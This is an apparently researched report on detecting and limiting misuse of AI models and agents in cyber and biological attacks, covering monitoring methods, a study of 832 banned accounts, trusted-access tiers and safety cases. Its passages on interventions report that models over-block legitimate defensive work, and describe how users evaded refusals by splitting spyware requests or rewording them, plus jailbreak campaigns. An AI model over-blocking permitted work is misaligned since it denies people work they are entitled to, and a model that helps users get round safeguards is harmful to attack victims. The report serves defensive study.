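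Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives two other reasons why attacks are rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risk, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism. The article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

But the trial also provides evidence against the sceptics. Cell culture was supposed to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group learned it within eight weeks without a teacher. AI also helped most with this task. Molecular cloning went worse, partly because of the models' desk work. The results show that a long laboratory project is very hard for beginners, but not that tacit skill is the main reason.

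The argument from tacit skill also has little bearing on people who already have that skill. A trained microbiologist with a grievance knows how to culture cells, and a state laboratory employs many people with practical experience. For them, agents take over the part of the work that the trial's participants found least reliable when chatbots provided it.

Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author of the desk-based study of novices, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that he anticipated a major disruption or even a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". Nothing in the public record supports a forecast that specific. The same article reports Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants who used several chatbots for combat operations and explosives, so some violent groups are clearly willing to seek such help from AI. Repeating the 2025 trial with current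 agents would be more informative about beginners than forecasts or further written tests. If a quarter of the participants completed the core tasks, up from about 6% in 2025, practical skill would no longer be much of a barrier to beginners.

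## Detecting misuse across a long workflow

The steps of a harmful workflow, like the Moscow procurement manager's requests, can look ordinary one at a time, so a developer looking for misuse has to decide how much of a customer's activity to examine at once. Examining more activity together can reveal misuse that would otherwise be missed, but it takes longer, costs more per case and requires storing more data about honest customers.

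| Level | What goes in | What reads it | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | One prompt and the model's answer | A classifier or a probe | A score within moments | A harmless-looking step in a harmful job |
| Session | The steps of one piece of work, in order | An automatic summary, then a classifier | A short account of the goal and progress | Work spread over several sessions |
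| Account | Weeks of sessions, with login and payment records | Scoring software and human investigators | A risk score or a case file | One operator with several accounts |
| Linked accounts | Accounts that share details, code or targets | Matching software and investigators | A picture of one operation | Well-separated accounts, and work done with another company's model |
| Outside intelligence | Reports from victims, security firms, governments and other developers | Investigators | A new lead, or confirmation of an old one | Attacks that nobody has discovered |

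### Reading requests and sessions

A classifier is a separate model that reads text and scores it for signs of prohibited use. The developer chooses a cut-off, and anything that scores above it triggers an alert. A lower cut-off catches more misuse but also flags more honest work.

A probe reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. As a model processes a request, it represents the request as long lists of numbers called activations. The developer records the activations for many harmful and harmless examples, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. In the simplest kind of probe, the score for a new request is a weighted sum:

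score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so running a probe on every request adds very little computation, whereas a classifier has to process the text again. A probe may also detect a harmful request that avoids the obvious words, provided the model represents the meaning. But its output is only a number, which doesn't show an investigator why the alert was raised, and it can miss kinds of misuse that were absent from its training examples. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has extended both its classifiers and its probes to cover the techniques most associated with high-risk users, but they do not give either tool's error rate.

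An agent's scaffold usually resends the earlier steps with each call to the model, so the fortieth request in a job may include most of the previous 39 steps. This helps the developer detect misuse, but it helps less when a lead agent divides the job, because each subordinate agent receives only its own part.

A long session can contain hundreds of pages of code and program output, too much for a person to read routinely. A model can summarise it in parts, then combine the summaries and answer fixed questions, such as what the operator wanted and whose systems the agent reached. The order of the steps helps distinguish misuse from ordinary work. Someone who copies a database and then restores it on another machine is probably testing a backup, while an agent that tries dozens of passwords, gets in and then copies the database is more likely to be stealing it. However, a summary can omit a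 crucial detail or repeat the operator's false explanation of the work.

Operators can also spread a campaign over many sessions. Anthropic found that the espionage group GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume the campaign. The agent has to read these notes to continue, so if it runs on the developer's service, one session may show the developer much of the campaign's history.

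### Accounts and the links between them

Reviewing an account's history can make up for a detection tool that misses most malicious sessions. Suppose a malicious account runs 20 sessions, and the tool flags only 10% of malicious sessions and 0.1% of honest ones. If the sessions are independent, the tool has an 88% chance of flagging the malicious account at least once, compared with 2% for an honest account with 20 sessions. If the developer acts only after two alerts, the chances fall to 61% and 0.02%. In practice, an honest security tester's sessions resemble one another, so a tester who triggers one alert will probably trigger more.

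Investigators can link accounts through payment details, network addresses, shared project files or common targets. Anthropic treated the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates as parts of one operation because their approaches and objectives matched, even though they seemed to use their own tools and workflows. Such links can be mistaken, because unrelated criminals may learn from the same public material and honest colleagues often share a network and a codebase.

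Links between accounts are especially useful when most of an operator's accounts look innocent. The Russian drone-swarm team had nine accounts, and eight of them looked innocent. An average over all nine would have hidden the problem, so investigators should judge a group of accounts by the most worrying one.

### Information from outside

VentureBeat reports that the security company Gambit uncovered a breach of Mexican government agencies while testing new ways of hunting for attackers. The attackers had used Claude, and when it did not give them what they needed, they asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through the network. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see the requests sent to the other. An investigator with evidence from the victim can connect activity that no single AI company could piece together from its own records.

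Public reporting can also support an identification. Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 to Russian espionage is consistent with public reports on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. Investigators can then use their findings to improve monitoring at the other levels. For example, after banning GTG-10007's accounts, Anthropic added monitoring to find related activity.

Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, argues that defenders inside a victim's network need to look at behaviour as well as traditional indicators such as known malicious files. Beckwith works for a security vendor, but the advice fits the recorded cases, in which attackers often used valid passwords and standard tools.

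### Adding up weak signals

A sign that is only slightly more common in misuse than in honest work is nearly worthless alone, but many such signs together can be strong evidence. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in malicious accounts than in honest ones. If the signs are independent, the odds of misuse are:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

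Suppose the odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 100,000, and each sign of misuse doubles them. After ten signs, the odds are about 1 to 98, so the account is still 99% likely to be honest. After 17, misuse is slightly more likely than not. After 20, the odds are about 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%.

In practice, signs of misuse are rarely independent, because one innocent explanation can account for many of them. An honest user who scans a network is probably a security tester, and security testers also try passwords, look for known flaws and write up the results. Once the developer has seen the scan, the other signs are almost as likely from an honest user as from a malicious one, so they should barely change the odds. If the 20 signs provided only as much evidence as five independent ones, the odds of misuse would be 32 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.03%. Software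 that multiplied all 20 as if they were independent would report a 91% chance.

Dependence between signals can also make them stronger evidence of misuse together than they are separately. Novelists write ransom notes and office workers sort company files, but very few honest people write a ransom note naming a real company and also sort that company's files. Similarly, the Moscow manager's requests for quotes became suspicious only when seen alongside the briefings to the director.

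Developers have too few past cases to learn directly how suspicious each combination of signs is. Twenty signs that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations, and Guru and colleagues had enough detail to study only 832 malicious accounts from a year. Developers therefore have to use simpler statistical models, backed by human judgement about which signs share a cause.

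### Ten million sessions

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer examines 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A tool that detects 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones would produce 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

A second check can make the list of alerts short enough to review. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the remaining alerts are correct. At ten minutes per alert, investigators would need about 1,680 hours to review the first list but only 31 hours for the second. The developer would miss 14 of the 100 malicious sessions, four more than with the first tool alone.

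Together, the two checks raise the odds of misuse by a factor of 85,500, about as much as 16 independent signs that each double them. But the second check helps this much only if it uses different evidence from the first. If a request-level classifier flags a session for its security vocabulary, a second classifier that responds to the same vocabulary will confirm many of the mistakes. If the second classifier kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of the alerts on the list would be correct. A summary of the whole session, or the customer's history, is more likely to provide new evidence.

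The results also depend on how common misuse is. Developers cannot measure this directly because they know only about the misuse they find. If just ten of the 10 million sessions were malicious, the same two checks would leave about nine true alerts and 100 false ones.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from those Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026, selecting accounts with enough detail to identify the users' methods. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations. The sample leaves out operators Anthropic didn't detect, and probably many who revealed little before they were banned.

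The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods described in the summary and matched them to version 18 of the MITRE catalogue. The catalogue groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as gaining entry or collecting data. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Anthropic found 560 of them (67%) developing malware and 65% hiding code from security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. GTG-1002, whose agents worked through live networks, was therefore far from typical.

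### How ARiES scores an account

Guru and colleagues rated each account with their AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which adds three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers the user's intent and technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how easily the interface can automate actions.
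- Impact, up to 30 points, combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' assessments of actual or potential consequences.

Conventional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, since an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted to identify accounts that deserve attention, and multiplication can hide some of them. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user accidentally produces working attack code. The product is zero because the user has no harmful intent, even though the model has produced something dangerous. In another, a criminal has built working malware but has no known victim. With 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, this account would score 60 if the points were added and zero if they were multiplied.

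The researchers acknowledge that adding up the points produces a measure of how concerning an account is, not a prediction of whether an attack will succeed. The total can also rate harmless intent as dangerous, since an account with no points for threat could still score 65, well above the study's average of 46.8. This matters little for accounts that Anthropic has already banned, but it would be a serious problem if the company ranked all its customers this way.

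### Why the risk scores rose

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as a change in what users were doing. Searches for valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's shorter summary. These changes point towards more work inside networks that users had already entered.

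But they are small next to a 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. The most common techniques barely changed, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. The researchers concede that better detection may have contributed, because finding a larger share of the serious cases makes them look more common. More capable models could also have raised the vulnerability part of the score, even if users made the same requests as before. And if many accounts had scored just below the threshold for medium risk, an increase of a few points would have moved them all across it. The rise is a reasonable warning that misuse is getting more serious, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how fast.

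### What predicted a high score

Security teams have often judged attackers by their skill and by how many techniques they use, but neither predicted much in this study. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the other parts of the total score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each measure accounts for less than 8% of the variation. According to IT-Online, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

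The type of technique was more informative. Users who had help with lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, nearly ten points above the mean, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. Hiding code was about as common among low-risk users as among high-risk ones. But lateral movement alone would be a poor way to detect misuse, because it was absent from more than 93% of the accounts.

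These findings probably understate how useful skill and technique counts are for finding misuse in the first place, because every account in the study had already done enough to get banned. Similarly, height predicts success poorly among professional basketball players but much better in the general population. Anthropic would have to compare the banned accounts with ordinary ones to learn which signs separate attackers from honest customers, and the study included no ordinary accounts.

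The scores also depend on judgements made within one company. Anthropic found the accounts, summarised them and rated the consequences, partly with the same kinds of classifiers that help it find misuse. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, but an agent's competent work could make a beginner look like an expert. An investigator who sees lateral movement may also give more points for impact, which would create part of the link between lateral movement and impact scores. To check for one form of circularity, the researchers left skill out of the score. The six highest-ranked accounts stayed in the same order, and the overall ranking hardly changed. The ranking therefore depends little on Claude's skill grades, but this check doesn't test whether the other judgements are right.

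Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. The study does not mention anyone outside Anthropic rescoring the accounts. Outside analysts could check the ratings by scoring a sample of the same case files without seeing Anthropic's scores.

### Orchestration as a signal

Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk users stand out by orchestration, or how they get agents to link many techniques into one operation. Version 18 of the MITRE catalogue had no entry for orchestration. *C0062*, the security vendor Glexia's copy of MITRE's later entry on GTG-1002, lists 26 techniques, such as scanning for flaws and querying databases. One is obtaining an AI tool. The description mentions that agents automated the operation, but no technique covers linking its steps.

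The gap arises because each entry in the catalogue describes one way to reach one goal, while orchestration concerns the order and pace of many such actions, and who chose them. In the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees calls the catalogue "a vocabulary, not a checklist" and notes that attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones. An operator who asks about 16 techniques over six months would produce the same list of techniques as an agent that carries out all 16 in an hour.

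The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has since announced new techniques that involve AI and an entry on the Mexican breach. According to Rees, the additions include direct and indirect prompt injection. MITRE's *AI Agent*, part of a separate catalogue called ATLAS, covers attackers who take control of an agent already running on a victim's system. Neither prompt injection nor taking over a victim's agent is the same as an attacker directing their own agents through a whole campaign. The October additions narrow the gap in MITRE's coverage but probably don't close it, because the summary does not mention orchestration.

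Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics, and they say their organisation and MITRE are discussing changes. An orchestration entry would be more useful to AI developers than to network defenders, who are the catalogue's main users, because defenders can see that an intruder moved between servers within seconds but not whether a person or a model made the decision. Changes to the catalogue also make it harder to track trends. In April, MITRE split defence evasion, the study's largest category, into two tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, spring 2026), so anyone repeating the study will have to map the old cases again.

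Anthropic is developing its own signals for orchestration, but each has an honest counterpart:

| Proposed signal | What it could mean in an attack | Honest work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps without instructions | Agents explore a network while the operator is away | Agents translate and repair a large program overnight |
| The AI decides where to go next | An agent chooses another system after finding a password | An agent traces a fault from one program to another |
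| Outside tools connected to the model | Agents run scanners against a victim | A company tests its own defences |

Sumner's Bun port was far more automated than most attacks, so orchestration alone is weak evidence of intent. It is most informative when the operator is also targeting something they don't own or holding data they have no reason to have. It will become a weaker sign of misuse as more honest customers adopt agents, but it will still be a good measure of how much harm a malicious operator could do.

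### Privacy and zero data retention

To detect misuse that spans more than one session, a developer has to keep records, mostly about people who have done nothing wrong. Some business customers arrange for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers after processing them. The terms vary, and some allow exceptions.

| What the developer keeps | What monitoring can still do |
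|---|---|
| Nothing | Score each request and watch a session while it runs |
| Scores without text | Notice repeated alerts on an account, but not check the reason for them |
| Flagged text only | Investigate alerts, but not activity that looked harmless at the time |
| All text for 30 days | Search the past month when a new lead arrives |

Privacy matters more with agents than with chatbots. A chatbot receives what a person chooses to type, whereas an agent may read a company's entire codebase, a doctor's patient files or a lawyer's correspondence. Many of the people described in those files never agreed to share anything with an AI company. Stored text can leak, an employee can misuse it, and a court or government can demand it. If journalists and dissidents expect a company to keep everything, they may stop using its tools for sensitive work.

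Keeping records helps because some misuse becomes recognisable only later. If a security firm reports a break-in three weeks after it happened, the developer needs those three weeks of records to find the operator's account and any other victims. Anthropic could not have searched for biological research linked to certain state institutions without stored data. But that search also illustrates the loss of privacy, since most of what it found was ordinary civilian science.

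Keeping only scores can be unfair to honest customers. A security tester with five alerts would look like a suspect in the records, and the text that could clear them would be gone. A better compromise is to keep the text briefly, restrict who can read it and record every time someone does. Zero retention is easier to justify for a hospital or bank that monitors its own staff and whose identity the developer has checked than for an anonymous account. Even then, anyone who stole the hospital's access key would get the same privacy as the hospital.

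### The cost of wrong suspicion

In the example of 10 million sessions, 100 of the 186 alerts left after both checks concern honest work. If the developer treated every alert as proof, it would falsely accuse more people than it correctly identified. Those falsely accused would mainly be people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security researchers, virologists and journalists who study extremists. They could lose a tool they need for their job, or come under suspicion from an employer or the police, often without learning what triggered the alert.

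Failing to act also harms people, as the roughly 200 organisations whose data criminals took through one software provider could attest. A simple rule weighs the two. If p is the probability that an alert is correct, a response is worthwhile when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm to an honest customer

A response based on the first tool alone is justified only if it would prevent at least 111 times as much harm as it does to an honest customer. After the second check, it would need to prevent only about 1.2 times as much. Even a weak alert can justify a closer look, which does little harm to an honest customer, but a ban or a report to the police needs much better evidence.

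The rule treats all harm as comparable, but a developer might reasonably give extra weight to a possible catastrophe. The rule also requires an honest estimate of p, which a developer could get by having investigators review a random sample of alerts. Guru and colleagues report how many malicious accounts they studied, but not how many honest customers Anthropic's tools flagged.

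## Intervening before, during and after a workflow

A developer that acts early has little evidence to act on. Before a customer uses a model, the developer knows at most who they are and what they say they want it for. Once an agent starts work, the developer can also see what it does. After an attack, a victim may confirm the misuse, but by then the developer can prevent only further harm.

### Withholding a capability

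The most thorough safeguard is not to offer a dangerous capability at all. The developer then doesn't have to recognise misuse, but honest users lose all the capability's benefits. Withholding fails if somebody steals access or another developer releases an equally capable model. In a staged release, the developer gives the capability to a few trusted users first and widens access later, so defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

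Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company chose these partners because, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The release history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records an expansion to about 150 more organisations. A company does not always decide alone who gets a model. The same history records that Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period and returned for some American organisations after the US government lifted export controls.

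According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners had reported by October at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of only some partners. The main benefit of a staged release is that partners can fix flaws before attackers find them, but these counts do not show how many they fixed in time. Anthropic said in May that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. The benefit of a longer head start is therefore limited by how fast defenders can do that work.

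### Who gets trusted access

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Trusted access programmes like this one give verified users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, grew out of a scheme that, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, started in February with automated identity checks.

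| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to incidents and confirming flaws | Identity and a description of the work, with a decision in about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Proof of past testing work and staff background checks, taking two weeks or more |
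| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | A detailed review with the US government, with no set deadline |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models | Identity, and a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, with specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

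Anthropic offers its most capable models in every tier and relaxes the safeguards as the checks get stricter. An independent researcher with a paid account, a passport and a suitable description of their work can now apply to use a Mythos model, which only about 50 partners could use in the spring. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users and reduces refusals only for Red users. Users need further approval for its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to selected Red customers on 5 November and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks.

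Both companies also protect user accounts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the stolen key that attackers used for about three weeks would have stopped working within a week. From 15 December, the Defense tier will stop accepting such keys. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so approved users must switch it on for work that needs it.

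Anthropic tested its tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack challenges, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives almost the same success rate, 67.6%, with no safeguards.

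A criminal who obtained a Red Team account could therefore do about as well on these challenges as with an unprotected model. Anthropic still prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, but much of the protection depends on choosing the right customers and monitoring what they do. The Defense result is harder to interpret because a block "at some point" could come at the second step or the second-to-last, and an attacker might finish a nearly complete job by hand.

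Vetting can also let the wrong person in. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, concludes from early approvals that public work, such as published research and credit for finding flaws, counts most. Yet one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have earned rewards for reporting flaws to extortion victims. If that is true, a good public record does not prove good intentions, though unlike an anonymous account, it gives the developer a name to investigate.

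### Intervening while the agent works

Once a customer has access, the developer can intervene in several ways, which differ in how much they disrupt honest work.

| Intervention | What triggers it | Cost to an honest user | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model judges a request harmful | Has to explain the task again or use another tool | Each request looks harmless alone |
| Real-time block | A classifier's score passes the cut-off | Loses an answer, perhaps midway through a job | The misuse is unlike the classifier's training examples |
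| Pause | A suspicious series of steps | Waits for a review while the job sits half finished | The operator continues by hand or with another model |
| Request for confirmation | A risky step, such as entering a new system | Has to attend to work meant to run unattended | The person misusing the agent approves the step |
| Weaker model | A request on a restricted subject | Gets poorer work | The weaker model is good enough |
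| Limit on speed or tools | Unusual volume, or an unverified customer | Large jobs slow down, or necessary tools are missing | The operator splits the work among accounts or runs the tools separately |

Refusals block some misuse, but users can work around them. In Anthropic's case of GTG-30006, an Iranian who built spyware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions, and the user still ended up with working components for recording keystrokes and stealing passwords. In another case, Claude objected to parts of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, but the operator proposed milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

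Real-time blocks work independently of the model's own judgement. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that detect and block activity such as ransomware development or large-scale data theft in individual requests. OpenAI has trained one specialised model to consider the target as well as the technique when deciding whether to refuse. SiliconANGLE reports that customers cannot use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in production systems, the live systems that a business depends on. This rule would stop many intruders, but also a tester whose client had agreed to have its live website tested.

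Asking the operator for confirmation mainly prevents accidents. It helps against misuse only if the answer proves something, such as that the customer controls the system being tested. The request for confirmation can instead go to someone other than the operator. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, checks in more often with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

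Restricting the bird flu researcher to weaker models seems to have limited the help they got, though that judgement is Anthropic's own. A weaker model is less of an obstacle in cyberattacks, where modest help with familiar methods can be enough.

Limiting an agent's speed can delay an attack. If a limit made an agent work ten times more slowly, a three-hour intrusion would take 30 hours, provided the model's speed determined its length. But the same limit would have stretched the two-day translation stage of Sumner's Bun project to 20 days. Limiting only unverified customers who are attacking other people's systems would be much fairer, though the developer would first have to detect the attacks.

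### Bans, warnings and shared intelligence

After finding misuse, a developer normally bans the accounts. A mistaken ban can seriously harm an honest customer, and a determined operator may soon return. The reseller in the chikungunya case was back within days. A fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expected that operator to try again, so it built detection around the operator's behaviour, which would still work if the operator changed names.

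The effect of a ban depends on how fast the developer finds the operator's next account. If an operator takes three days to return and then works for 30 days before the next ban, bans remove about 9% of their working time (3 days out of 33). If the developer finds each new account in three days, bans remove half. The effect is larger if the operator loses saved work or has to pay for a new identity each time.

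A ban also leaves the operator with whatever the agent has already produced, such as the Yemen cell's offline simulation toolkit. In cyberattacks, the developer can limit further harm by warning victims, who can then change passwords and shut the intruder out. Anthropic contacted victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, as well as governments and other companies. A warning may not reach anyone who can act on it, and a mistaken one can prompt an expensive search for a nonexistent intruder.

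Other companies can act on parts of an operation that the developer cannot reach. In September, Anthropic described a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to hold conversations and other companies' models for other tasks. Anthropic gave its findings to those AI companies, and details of the apps to Apple and Google, whose app stores distributed them. Developers also receive information from outsiders. Anthropic found the Central African propaganda operation after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. However, sharing information reduces privacy, and if the first company has accused an honest customer, several others may repeat the mistake.

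Developers also use each case to retrain their classifiers, which may protect future targets but doesn't help existing victims. Anthropic says it uses its findings to improve its safeguards, but it has not published error rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards improved. Retraining can fail if the classifier gets better at catching only older methods, or if it learns to block legitimate work that resembles misuse.

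### Acting before the attack ends

To stop an attack, the developer has to finish responding before the harm is done:

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm

An AI developer's time to prevent the harm begins with the first step it can see. If an attacker breaks in by hand and starts the agent afterwards, as probably happened in Google's six-hour case, the break-in gives the developer no warning.

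Anthropic reports that some attackers completed breaches in two to three hours, while its investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days. Anthropic spent those days mapping a large operation and could ban accounts before it had finished, but an investigation on that scale is still too slow to stop a single fast intrusion.

The times in this table are hypothetical, except for the ten days.

| Response | Detection | Decision and action | Stops a two-hour intrusion? | Stops a six-hour intrusion? |
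|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | Seconds | Seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic pause, then review | 30 minutes | Seconds to pause | Yes | Yes |
| Ban by an investigator on duty | 30 minutes | 2 hours | No | Yes |
| Ban on the next working day | 30 minutes | 16 hours | No | No |
| Full investigation | Part of the ten days | Part of the ten days | No | No |

In these examples the human decision takes most of the time. A pause keeps the agent from acting while the investigator decides, and it harms honest customers less than a ban. In the earlier example of 10 million sessions, the first tool raised about 10,000 false alerts. If each caused a one-minute pause while an automatic second check ran, honest customers would wait about 170 hours in total. If the 100 honest sessions still under suspicion then waited an hour each for human review, that would add 100 hours. This is little harm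 across 10 million sessions, provided that agents stop at a safe point and do not leave a customer's database half updated.

Slower responses can still help, because the harm usually continues after an intrusion. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, so even in the six-hour case a warning the next day could prevent many later break-ins. Extortionists need time to sort data and negotiate, and spies may return to the same network for months.

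A ban can also protect later victims. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, about one every three hours. If the attacks were evenly spaced and a developer had cut off the attacker's access after 24 hours, about 22 of the companies would have escaped. A ban that comes too late to stop any one intrusion can therefore still limit a campaign. A ban after ten days would have protected none of the 30, though it could have prevented any later attacks the attacker had planned.

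An AI company's staff can monitor use only where they can see the alerts. Anthropic's programme normally requires human review of automatic alerts, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support such review. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if Anthropic has exempted them from data retention. For those customers, protection has to rely more on identity checks and automatic blocks.

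### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use. No single refusal rate or response time is enough to show that a model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, works through a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. It enters this measurement into an uplift model to estimate how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter. After release, it repeats the estimate as new evidence arrives.

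As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack. Each has a 2% chance of success without the AI and a 10% chance with it, so an unprotected model raises the number of successes from 20 to 100. Suppose also that the red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes weeks, and the developer estimates that only 5% of attackers would manage it. Those 50 people would succeed five times and the other 950 would succeed 19 times, so the model would add four successes a year instead of 80. If the developer had set a limit of ten additional successes a year, the safeguards would be sufficient.

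This conclusion holds only while the safeguards remain hard to evade. If someone publishes an easy method and 80% of attackers can use it, the model adds successes at a rate of 64 a year. If the developer fixes the weakness within a week, the year's total rises only from four to about five, but if the fix takes six months, the total reaches 34, well over the limit. A developer that wants to rely on such an argument must therefore show that it can find and repair weaknesses quickly.

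The estimates can be wrong because a red team may be less skilled or less patient than the attackers, and nobody knows precisely how much effort a criminal will tolerate. Average refusal rates can mislead too. In one campaign to copy Claude's abilities, an AI company tried more than 12,000 requests that used different techniques. The great majority failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger operation. AISI's six-hour search for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is more useful evidence for a safety case than a high average refusal rate, because it measures how much work a capable attacker would need.

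For agents, the red team should attempt whole workflows, with saved notes and several accounts. Anthropic's test of its access tiers moved towards this by using multi-stage attacks, but it measured the safeguards against a benchmark. The Iranian spyware case suggests that the safeguards would do worse against someone who disguises the work. A safety case would also be more convincing if an outside body chose the red team and reviewed the assumptions, since the developer profits from a favourable answer.

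### Does blocking hurt defenders more?

Many security professionals complain that attackers can ignore restrictions that defenders have to obey. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. SecurityBrief US quotes Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode, who says attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". ArmorCode has gained access through Anthropic's programme, so he is also advertising the company.

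The companies concede part of the complaint. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Even approved users encounter mistaken blocks. Small organisations are probably affected most. A testing firm without an established accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job before Anthropic will consider it for the Red Team tier. Individuals cannot apply for that tier, however skilled. High demand has pushed the wait beyond two weeks.

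On the other side of the argument, attackers and defenders whom a model blocks both fall back on older or open-weight models, which are weaker than the best ones. Defenders can then get verified and return to the better model, while most criminals would need fraud or theft to do so. Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The researcher considered the block correct, but this is one favourable case, from someone with a public record of security work. Anthropic also says that reviewing code, fixing known flaws and sorting security alerts do not require special access.

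Restricted models have also produced a great deal of defensive work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. OpenAI also used the model on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. According to The Vanguard USA, that search cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on the same day, attackers could have run similar searches before the fixes were ready. OpenAI's *Daybreak* announces $1 billion in credits for defenders, which helps those who qualify but cannot afford the best models.

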